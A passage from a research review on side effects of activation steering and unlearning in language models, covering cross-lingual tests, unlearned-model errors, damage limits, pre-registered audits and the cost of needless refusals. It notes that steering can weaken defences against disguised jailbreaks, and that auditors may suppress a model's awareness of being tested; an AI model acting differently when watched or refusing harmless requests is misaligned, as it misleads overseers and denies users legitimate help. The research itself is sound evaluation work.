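A setting passed only if it kept its intended effect and its losses stayed within the limit. The intended effect carried over to the second set, where it averaged 12.4 percentage points, compared with 12.5 on the first. Most failures at the strictest limit came from the ability tests, though some may reflect wide intervals rather than real damage.

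New questions of the same kind are still an easy test. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths using English prompts, then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steered Gemma-2-2B usually expressed the target concept about as well as in English, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of 13 methods and the loss of fluency for 9. With RePS, the loss of relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82. Ding, Hu and colleagues (*FaithSteer-BENCH*, 2026) stress-tested steering under conditions closer to real use and found that many methods work only for particular prompts, without shifting the model's internal state in a stable way.

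Side effects may also appear on only one type of prompt. When Pope and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 held up on prompts that asked the model to complete passages, often about named people. The unlearned model left more blanks and made more factual errors. Tests of safety behaviours should include jailbreaks, since Goyal and Daumé found that steering could weaken a model's defences against disguised harmful requests without affecting its refusals of plain ones.

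### How much damage to accept

So far, researchers have set damage limits mostly to compare methods. Karvonen and colleagues required 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects, and Raj tried allowing losses of 1, 3 and 5 points. Raj warns that meeting these limits does not make an intervention safe to deploy.

A developer has an incentive to set a generous limit on side effects, especially after seeing the results. Publishing the limits before testing would reduce this incentive, and Luo and colleagues registered their audit in advance for similar reasons. For a high-stakes use, the people who bear the risk should also have a say in the limits, perhaps through a regulator or an independent evaluator. For example, removing a model's knowledge of hazardous biology protects the public but may give students worse answers about ordinary biology. A benchmark can measure both effects, but it can't determine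 how to weigh them against each other.

The right limit on side effects also depends on the use. In an audit, nobody relies on the steered model's answers, so a loss of 5 points in mathematics may not matter if the model can still carry out the staged task. Side effects on caution or refusal matter much more because they distort the misconduct rate. Their effect on that rate needs to be smaller than the difference the auditor wants to detect.

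A deployed safeguard affects every user. If a model handles 10 million harmless requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of needless refusals adds 10,000 refusals a day. Attackers will look for the inputs on which the safeguard works worst, so the limit for harmful requests should apply to the worst jailbreak tested, not to the average.

Strict limits on side effects may rule out steering. With an allowed loss of 1 point, Raj's procedure chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases. That can be acceptable for a deployed safeguard if a prompt or separate filter does the same job with less damage. An auditor who wants to suppress a model's awareness of being tested has fewer alternatives and may have to accept larger side effects and report them with the result.
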